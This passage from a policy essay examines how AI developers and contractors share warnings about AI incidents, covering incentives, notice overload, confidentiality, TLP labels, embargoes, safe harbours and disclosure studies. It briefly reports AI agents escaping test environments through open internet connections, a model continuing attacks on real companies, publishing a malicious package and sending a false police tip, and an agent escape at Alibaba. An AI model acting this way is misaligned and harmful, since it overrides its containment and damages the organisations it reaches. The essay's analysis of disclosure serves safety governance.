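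*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) reports a similar pattern for flaws in AI agents that read and send email. The researchers contacted four suppliers of the software frameworks used to build such agents, and 63 makers of finished products. All four framework suppliers acknowledged the flaws, but only 18 of the product makers did. Suppliers of shared components may be easier to reach, and a fix in a framework could help many products at once. However, an acknowledgement alone does not protect anyone, and the flaws were still unrepaired when the paper came out.

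Neither campaign had a control group, so some of the repairs might have happened without a notice. Both concerned flaws that researchers had found, not incidents in which a model had already caused harm. No randomised trial of warnings between AI developers seems to exist yet. With only a few leading companies, a trial would have little statistical power, and withholding an urgent warning from half of them would be hard to justify.

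A sender may have nowhere to send the notice. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned AI security in their disclosure policies. A developer could still phone someone it knows at a company without a channel, but an outside researcher or a supplier with no contacts there might give up.

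### When companies share without a legal duty

A developer that shares a warning bears a cost while others get most of the benefit, as in the sender's calculation for a single notice. Regular exchange can make sharing worthwhile for the sender too. Suppose two developers each find one flaw a month that could harm the other. Sharing it costs the sender $100,000 and makes the recipient $280,000 better off. If both share, each gains $180,000 a month.

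If one developer withholds a warning, it saves $100,000 that month. The other developer then stops sharing as well, so the first loses the $180,000 it would have gained in each later month. Sharing is worthwhile if the chance that the exchange continues for another month is more than about 36 per cent ($100,000 divided by $280,000). Developers who expect to work alongside each other for years should meet this condition easily, but a developer dealing with a company only once has little reason to share.

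The arrangement breaks down if one side contributes much more than the other. A developer that sends three warnings for each one it receives spends $300,000 to gain $280,000. It will eventually want to stop, even though it probably has the best research team and the most useful warnings. It might continue if the other members paid part of its costs or gave it something else in return, such as access to their test tools.

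Free-riding is also hard to spot in a large exchange, because a member that sends no warnings for six months may be withholding them or may have found nothing. It still receives everyone else's warnings unless the exchange excludes members that do not contribute. Exclusion would leave an exposed company uninformed, which defeats part of the exchange's purpose.

Members can also free-ride by doing less testing of their own. In a variant of the ten-developer example, nobody has found the flaw yet and each developer has a 30 per cent chance of finding it. If they keep their findings secret, seven stay exposed on average. If every finder warns the others and 80 per cent of those warned act, the average falls to 1.6. But developers who expect warnings might test less. If each one's chance of finding the flaw falls to 10 per cent, an average of 4.6 stay exposed, mainly because there is a 35 per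 cent chance that nobody finds it.

In this example, sharing still leaves the group safer than secrecy, and would until each developer's chance of finding the flaw fell to about 4 per cent. But an exchange that measures success only by how quickly it distributes warnings could miss a decline in the work that produces them. The exchange could ask members to report the tests they have run as well as their findings.

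Competition discourages developers from sharing information about incidents, but a serious incident at any company could make customers distrust all AI agents or lead governments to restrict them. Developers that expect to suffer from each other's incidents have a selfish reason to warn each other. That reason is probably stronger for a dramatic break-in than for an obscure flaw that the public would never connect with the rest of the industry.

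### When an obligation helps

A duty to notify helps most when a warning would be valuable to others but the sender has no lasting relationship with them. It can also reassure a company that its competitors will have to disclose similar problems. But the duty changes behaviour only if a company expects silence to cost more than sharing. If sharing costs $100,000 and there is a 20 per cent chance that someone discovers the silence, the fine must be more than $500,000.

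Experts at the meeting that The Future Society summarised said that purely voluntary systems can miss serious incidents because companies fear lawsuits and damage to their reputations. They also said that companies may write poor reports just to comply if all reporting is mandatory. The summary recommends mandatory reports of severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses, but does not present this as a consensus.

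Those recommendations mainly concern reports to authorities, but a similar division would suit notice between companies. A developer could have a duty to tell known users of a shared component or contractor about a serious fault, what they should check and who is already acting. Sharing the full investigation could be voluntary. Recipients need the brief notice most urgently, and a regulator can more easily verify that a developer sent one than judge whether it shared every useful lesson.

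This duty would apply only to known shared exposures and would require the sender to name a specific check, so companies would have less reason to send vague notices to everyone. It would still leave out organisations that share a weakness but that the developer cannot reasonably identify.

### Too many notices

Suppose a company's security team can check ten notices a month. It receives ten, five of which concern the company's systems, and deals with all five. The company then joins more exchanges and receives 40 notices a month, eight of which concern its systems. If the team cannot tell which ones are relevant and picks ten at random, it will deal with only two relevant notices a month on average, down from five, even though more relevant notices are arriving.

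*Make notifications great again*, a 2017 study of warnings about internet servers, lists several ways a notice can fail. The sender may be unable to identify the right recipient, or the recipient may distrust, overlook or misunderstand the message. According to the study, these problems increase with the number of notices.

At hosting companies, high volume and unclear responsibility both discourage action. For *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at 24 hosting companies and web agencies in 11 countries. Most of the companies handled vulnerability notices routinely, but they generally regarded flaws in a customer's website as the customer's problem. Low fees and the large number of sites compromised every day gave them further reasons not to get involved. Earlier research cited in the paper suggests that many website owners undervalue their sites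 or do not know how to secure them.

The interviews cannot establish how much of the inaction was due to volume alone, but they show that better emails could still achieve little, because the host and the website owner each expect the other to make the repair. A notice to both would need to ask each for something it can do, for example that the host block an attack and the owner update the software.

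Leading AI developers probably aren't overloaded with notices yet, since few incidents have become public. Overload could quickly become a problem if developers began reporting every near miss to each other, or if deployers received separate warnings about each model, tool and supplier they use.

Recipients can also mistake several notices about one incident for reports of separate incidents. A company that belongs to two exchanges might hear about an incident from both of them, from a supplier and from a government agency. If each sender described it differently, staff could open four investigations into the same incident. A common incident number would let them combine the notices.

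### Conflicting instructions

Senders may also make conflicting requests. Suppose a testing contractor tells its clients to delete a faulty environment immediately, while an affected organisation's investigators ask them to preserve it as evidence. Deleting the environment could destroy the only record of what a client's model did, but leaving it running could keep a dangerous connection open. A client could address both concerns by disconnecting the environment from the internet and keeping a copy.

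When instructions conflict, a recipient can usually start with a step that limits the danger and is easy to reverse. It should then ask the senders to agree on the rest. The senders can avoid much of the confusion by dividing responsibility in advance. For example, the contractor could give instructions about the test environment, the developer about its model, and the affected organisation about evidence from its own systems. A coordinator could combine these into one message and tell recipients which earlier instructions the message replaces.

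Recipients may not follow every step of a notice, even when its instructions are consistent. After Heartbleed, website owners needed to repair the software, then replace the digital certificates that proved their sites' identity, in case attackers had stolen the keys. Within a month, owners had repaired 73 per cent of the vulnerable systems researchers had detected two days after the disclosure. But among popular sites that were vulnerable at that point, only 10 per cent had replaced their certificates, and 14 per cent of those had reused the old key, which gave them no extra protection. If a notice requires several steps, the sender should explain why the later ones matter and ask recipients to confirm each step separately.

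## Confidentiality: what it protects and what it costs

A company that warns others about an AI incident may give plaintiffs evidence, help attackers or expose the organisation its model broke into. These are serious reasons to withhold some information, but they rarely justify sending no warning. Organisations that weren't involved need to know what to check, and they can usually check it without knowing whose fault the incident was.

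| Reason for withholding | What a non-involved organisation needs | What the sender can usually leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | The fault and how to check for it | Who knew what and when, and any view on blame |
| Trade secrets | The behaviour and the conditions that produced it | Model design, training methods, full logs |
| Weaknesses attackers could use | The weakness, or a way to block it | A working attack, at least until a repair exists |
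| Personal data | Nothing about individuals | All of it |
| Criminal investigations | Signs to look for in its own records | Suspects, witnesses and lines of inquiry |
| Securities law | The fault and how to check for it | The effect on the company's finances |
| Competition law | The fault and how to check for it | Prices, release dates and business plans |

The risk of lawsuits is probably the strongest deterrent to candid reporting. A candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. US evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence, but they usually don't protect an investigation that explains why the repair was necessary. A short notice is therefore safer than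 a full analysis, although even a redacted notice shows that the sender knew about the fault by a certain date.

Trade secrets are easier to protect. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to set out what a company should record when someone attacks an AI agent. The list includes the agent's messages, reasoning, memory, permissions and tools, and much of this would be useful to a competitor. The paper distinguishes the evidence a company needs to keep from the information it discloses. Irregular's other clients, for example, could have checked their test environments without reading any of Claude's reasoning. Keeping the two apart is harder when the flaw is in a model's behaviour, because another developer may need the exact prompt that triggers it.

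An exploitable weakness is the hardest secret to keep out of a warning, because the recipient may need the dangerous details. The sender can still choose who receives those details first and when everyone else does.

Personal data should almost never prevent a warning. An agent's logs may contain customers' messages or files from the organisation it broke into, but a warning to other developers doesn't need to include any of this. The people whose data leaked do need to be told, because the incident affected them. Personal details can be scattered through long transcripts, though, so removing them takes time.

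Police may ask a victim to stay quiet so that a suspect does not destroy evidence. Hugging Face contacted law enforcement and still published a notice three days after the attack ended. If the attacker is an AI agent, alerting it is less risky because the developer can stop it and preserve its logs. But investigators may not know at first that the attacker is an AI agent, and the developer may have reason to fear prosecution itself.

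Securities law affects whom a company can tell first. US rules restrict listed companies from giving important news to selected investors or analysts before the public. A confidential warning to another company's security team generally falls outside those rules, though the recipients must not trade on it. The issue will matter more to AI developers as they sell shares to the public. Anthropic, for example, filed for a planned stock market listing in October 2026.

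Competition law allows rivals to warn each other about a fault, but they need to be careful about what they agree to do next. Two developers that independently stop using a faulty test environment face a fairly low legal risk. Each may want assurance that the other will stop too, but if they agree to stop together and delay their releases as a result, a competition authority might treat this as an agreement to restrict supply.

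### Sharing labels and embargoes

The Traffic Light Protocol, or TLP, is a set of labels that tell recipients how widely they may share a message. FIRST, the association of incident response teams, maintains it. The sender chooses a label, and a recipient who wants to share the message more widely than the label allows has to ask the sender first. The right-hand column shows what each label would have allowed if Irregular had used it to warn a client about its test environment.

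| Label | Who may see the message | Effect in Irregular's case |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it | A security chief could not ask an engineer to run the check |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | The client could search its own test records |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's own clients who need it | The client could also warn companies that use its models |
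| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public | Other testing companies could check for the same fault |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Owners of similar websites could check too |

Members of a security community follow TLP labels because they want to keep receiving messages. A TLP label is not a contract, and a legal duty to disclose can override it. The label also does not specify whether recipients may name the source, so a sender who wants anonymity has to ask for it separately.

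An overly strict label can defeat the purpose of a warning. A sender can avoid this by labelling parts of a message separately. Irregular could have marked the instructions for finding an open internet connection TLP:GREEN and the details of its client's tests TLP:AMBER+STRICT.

An embargo limits when people may share information, as in the coordinated disclosure of software flaws. Recipients accept a publication date before the sender gives them the details. The two sides should also agree on what would end the embargo early, such as a leak or evidence that attackers have found the flaw.

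In June 2017 researchers at Google told Intel and other chip makers about the first of the processor flaws later known as Meltdown and Spectre. The companies planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018. Outsiders noticed unusual changes to widely used software and began to work out why, so the news broke about a week early. The largest cloud companies had been preparing for months, while several smaller ones learned about the flaws from the press. Intel had not told the US government's computer emergency team either.

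An embargo therefore protects the organisations included in it but can leave others worse prepared when it ends. This may be acceptable for a processor flaw that takes months to repair. A contractor's clients can disconnect a faulty test environment in minutes, so an embargo on a warning about one should probably last days at most.

### Anonymity and immunity for pilots

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina describes reporting his own mistake to NASA's confidential system. Another radio call had drowned out part of an air traffic controller's instruction to stay out of a busy area of airspace. Accascina thought he had permission to enter and flew through a corner of it. No harm resulted, but the same misunderstanding could have been dangerous on another day.

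A pilot's name and contact details go on a separate strip of the report form. Once NASA staff have no more questions, they stamp the strip with the date and return it to the pilot. The pilot then has proof of having reported, and NASA has no record of who made the report. Before publication, staff also make other details less precise, for example by giving the month of an event but not the day.

If the FAA finds out about the mistake in another way, the pilot can produce the strip. The regulator can still record a violation, but will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, provided that:

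- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified
- the regulator has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot sent the report within ten days

NASA does not give this protection to reports of accidents or crimes, which it passes to the relevant authorities with the names attached. An AI version with these conditions would cover an engineer who spotted an open connection before a test, but probably not a developer whose model had already broken into three companies.

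Pustozerova and colleagues cite the EU's aviation rules as evidence that a system can require reports and still protect the people who make them. The rules require de-identification, and employers generally may not punish staff for honest mistakes they report.

### Why anonymity is weak among a few developers

De-identification works much better for pilots than it would for AI developers, because there are so many more pilots. The table assumes that a report could have come from any of 600,000 pilots or any of 12 developers, and that each detail is independent of the others. The fractions are invented.

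| Detail left in the report | Share of reporters it fits | Possible pilots | Possible developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 600,000 | 12 |
| Region, or testing contractor | One in three | 200,000 | 4 |
| Month | One in two | 100,000 | 2 |
| Type of aircraft or model | One in two | 50,000 | 1 |

The real cases would have been about as easy to identify. An anonymous report of a model breaking into three companies during a contractor's test would have fitted both Anthropic and Google. Adding that the break-ins began in April would have pointed to Anthropic, because Google's took place in May.

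Recipients can also use what they already know to help identify the developer. Irregular could have compared the report with its own test records. Each of its other known clients could have ruled itself out, leaving three possible developers. If two of those clients had told each other they weren't involved, they would have been left with two.

Naming the contractor makes the source much easier to identify, but the name is also what the contractor's clients most need to know. A central body could write two versions: one for those clients that names the contractor, and a public one that gives only the fault and how to check for it. Pustozerova and colleagues similarly suggest different levels of detail depending on whether a report is for the public, people trying to reproduce the incident or a court.

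For standard reports, they recommend replacing free text with fixed categories, each broad enough to contain several reports, because narrow categories can identify a company. Broad categories lose useful detail, however. If a central body divided the roughly 30 cases that developers disclosed between July and October 2026 evenly among ten categories, and published only categories with at least five reports, it would publish nothing, because each category would contain only about three. A single category for "containment failures" might be large enough, but readers would not learn from it that they should look for invented company names that matched real websites.

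Publishing only totals has another weakness. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a company could learn about a competitor's incident by submitting carefully chosen reports and combining them with the published figures. For example, if a category appears only once it contains five reports, a company could submit four false ones and, if the category then appeared, know that somebody had submitted a genuine one. The central body could prevent this by verifying reports before counting them, but it would then need to know who had sent them.

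A leading developer can therefore hope to stay anonymous to the general public, at least for a while, but not to its contractor or its closest rivals. It would probably benefit more from legal limits on how others can use its report than from anonymity.

### Legal privilege and public records

Legal privilege lets a company refuse to hand over confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. In the US, a related rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. After an incident, a developer might therefore ask its lawyers to hire the investigators, so that the report is harder for plaintiffs to obtain.

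This does not always work. After hackers stole data from the bank Capital One in 2019, its law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. A US court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the plaintiffs, because the bank already had a contract for similar work and would have needed such a report anyway. The bank had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. A company that wants to keep its analysis privileged therefore has a reason to show it to as few people as possible and to withhold it from competitors.

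Privilege covers the communications, not the underlying facts. A plaintiff can still ask an engineer under oath whether a test environment was connected to the internet. The company can also tell other organisations to check their own test environments without sending them its lawyers' analysis.

*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's legal exposure. Such a requirement could also warn other organisations. For example, "Confirm before every test that the environment cannot reach the internet" would have been useful to all of Irregular's clients and would have revealed little about Anthropic. But the advice is mainly about improving a company's own products, and others would benefit only if the company chose to share the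 requirement.

Companies also worry that anyone could request a report once the government has it. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, and California exempts developers' incident reports from its public records law. These exemptions limit what the public can demand, but they don't stop an authority from using a report to write a warning.

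Broad exemptions can hide the authority's mistakes as well as the company's. The messages tabled in Australia's parliament revealed the government's own delays in the Medicare case. An exemption for everything connected with an incident report could keep similar failures secret.

### The 2015 US sharing law

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 combines several protections. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the details of an attack method or a security weakness, and defensive measures. A company that shares these for cybersecurity purposes and follows the Act's rules receives:

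- protection from lawsuits over the act of sharing
- an exemption from federal competition law for exchanges with other companies
- assurance that giving information to the government does not waive privilege or trade secret protection
- an exemption from freedom-of-information requests for what it gives the government
- limits on regulators' use of that information against the company's lawful activities

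Before sharing, the company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. When it shares with the federal government, it generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's channel to keep its protection from lawsuits.

The Act lapsed on 1 October 2025. Congress revived it that November and extended it in early 2026, but only until 30 September 2026. Its status after that date is unclear, so a company would need to confirm that Congress has renewed it before relying on its protections. Short extensions also make it hard to set up a lasting exchange, because members cannot be sure the rules will be the same in a year.

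Even when in force, the Act may not cover every warning about an AI incident. It should cover the name of a malicious package that a model published, and it probably covers details of an open connection that let a model escape. It less clearly covers Claude Opus 4.7's tendency to keep attacking after recognising that a company was real, because this describes a model's behaviour and need not involve a flaw in anyone's security. A warning about the false tip to Philadelphia's police is even less likely to be covered.

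The protection from lawsuits also does not cover the incident itself. If a developer tells a rival how its model broke into a hospital, the Act can protect the developer from a claim that it should not have shared the information, but the hospital can still sue over the break-in.

The competition exemption is useful because it removes an excuse for rivals not to warn each other. It does not permit them to fix prices or divide markets, and an agreement to delay new models would go well beyond exchanging information about a threat. Even without the Act, an ordinary warning seems to carry little risk under competition law. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns.

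### What a safe harbour can promise

A safe harbour can prevent others from using a report as evidence, protect a company from claims about the act of reporting, or reduce the penalty for what went wrong. The EU's NIS2 directive offers fairly modest protection. Notifying an authority does not in itself increase the company's liability, but the company remains liable for any failure that caused the incident.

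*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, goes further and suggests protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also describes a kind of bond, which developers would pay before joining and get back in stages if they participated in good faith. The bond would give companies a reason to report, while immunity only removes a reason to stay silent.

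In the earlier example, the notice would cost its sender $100,000. Redaction cut that to $5,000 but risked making the notice less useful. A safe harbour that cut the cost by the same amount would let the sender keep the details in. But part of that saving might come at the expense of people who could no longer use the report in court, so not all of it would be a gain to society.

The trial safe harbours that GovAI recommends would be sensible, especially if protection depended on warning exposed organisations as well as the authority. A developer that reported a shared fault but did not tell the contractor's other clients would then get no protection. The law could also still allow victims to prove the same facts with other evidence.

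Outside researchers have a stronger claim to immunity than developers, since they usually did not create the danger. Longpre and Appel say that independent evaluators lack legal protection, and that many either do not report flaws or tell only one of the affected developers. Protecting researchers who tell every affected developer would do very little harm to potential victims.

### Evidence of silence

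McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records. After eight years, they have not done so in the way he wanted. He blames the legal system, because anyone suing for damages has to prove harm, and a company's own list of harms could help them do it. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaiting the result.

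This is one person's explanation, but he is unusually well placed to judge. McGregor also says that many companies keep complaints, bug reports and records of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes but aren't labelled "incidents". A company that contributes nothing to a public database may still be learning from its own mistakes, though other companies cannot learn from them.

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) measured how often incidents appear in companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They matched 307 incidents from McGregor's database to 21 listed companies, then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the following 12 months.

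| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the specific incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about a related technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only seven incidents, or 2.3 per cent, therefore received any substantive disclosure. The researchers checked for missed disclosures by reading all the relevant filings for 40 of the remaining incidents, and found none.

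The database relies on media reports, so all 300 incidents were already public in some form, and the figure does not mean that companies kept them secret. Chincholikar and Chawla did not search press releases, company websites or earnings calls, and they do not claim that anyone broke the law. They also excluded private companies, so the results do not cover OpenAI or Anthropic. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 78 per cent of the sample.

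The study is better evidence that filings are a poor source of warnings. Disclosures clustered around incidents with financial or legal consequences for the company, such as a loss of about $304 million at the property company Zillow. A company would have had little reason to disclose a fault that had no such consequences for it, even if the fault left a hundred other companies exposed. Even the general language was often only loosely related, since just 84 of the 278 cases mentioned both the relevant technology and the relevant type of harm.

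*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,901 incidents to see whether the companies had disclosed the type of risk involved. In half the cases, they had disclosed it neither before the incident nor in their next filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents. This is close to the other study's result, but both studies used the AI Incident Database, so their results are not fully independent.

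Filings covered the relevant risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2 per cent of broader social harms, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose risks that could cost them money and leave out harms for which nobody can easily hold them to account. Similarly, before an attack, owners of websites with weak passwords have no claim against a developer that knows about the danger and stays silent.

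Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, use the rule for cybersecurity incidents as a model for reporting AI incidents to investors. Applying it to AI could lead companies to report more incidents in their filings. But if companies had to disclose only what mattered to investors, they would still leave out many faults that mattered to other organisations.

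### Candour against accountability

Supporters of confidentiality argue that companies will write honest accounts of incidents only if they do not expect others to use those accounts against them. McGregor credits much of aviation's safety to treating a first failure as a chance to learn rather than a reason to punish. Pustozerova and colleagues report that fear of exposing commercial secrets has contributed to under-reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention.

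Publicity can also improve safety. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. OpenAI's public post in July 2026 led Anthropic to search its own records. A confidential report to an exchange that did not include Anthropic might not have prompted that search.

The comparison with pilots overstates the case for confidentiality. Aviation's immunity protects an individual from a penalty for a minor mistake, while the airline remains answerable for its aircraft and training. An AI safe harbour would protect the company itself. In a comment on Accascina's essay, Justin Philip Flores argues that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft in the wrong place without a report from the pilot, but outsiders depend on AI developers for most of the evidence about what their models did. An authority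 that promised confidentiality would often have no independent way to tell whether a report was complete.

Confidentiality also does not remove the advantage a company gives a rival by helping it avoid a mistake. At an industry event in October, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, defended the Open Secure AI Alliance against doubts that its members would share information with competitors. According to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), he pointed to the large number of participants but accepted that some would always ask whether sharing was best for their company. Even a large membership would be of little help if most members received information but rarely shared it.

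The case for confidentiality is stronger for near misses and minor faults, where there is no victim to compensate and the public might hear nothing without it. Once a model has harmed someone, secrecy does much more damage, because the affected organisation needs the facts to repair its systems and perhaps to seek compensation, and others may need them to judge whether to keep using the developer's products.

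### Confidential reports and published lessons

A compromise is to keep individual reports confidential but publish what others can learn from them. Accascina wants this to be the default for SAFE, the Open Secure AI Alliance's draft reporting scheme, as it already is for NASA's aviation reports.

SAFE's draft leaves companies considerable room to withhold lessons. Axios reports that members have to publish the 30-day report only "when appropriate", and Cybersecurity Dive quotes the condition that publication is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". Neither outlet reports who would decide whether a constraint applied. If the company decided, it could treat any threatened lawsuit as a legal constraint, and a lawsuit can last for years.

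Accascina asks whose safety such exceptions would protect. He accepts that the company should be able to correct errors and point out specific dangers, but does not want it to be the sole judge of whether publication is safe. He thinks exceptions should be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time.

These conditions seem right, but SAFE would need someone to apply them. An independent reviewer could read the confidential report, hear the company's objections and decide what to publish by the 30-day deadline. To delay publication further, the company would have to identify the harmful detail and explain why removing it was not enough. A pending lawsuit would be a poor reason to withhold information on how to find a fault, though it might justify leaving out who knew about it.

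Lessons also have to be easy to find. Flores mentions an escape by ROME, an AI agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, which its developers described as an anecdote in a much longer research paper. He says the media did not cover it for months. SAFE could avoid this by publishing each check separately from the account of the incident, in a form that security teams can search or run automatically. Organisations with the same urgent fault would still need private notice well before the public lesson appeared.
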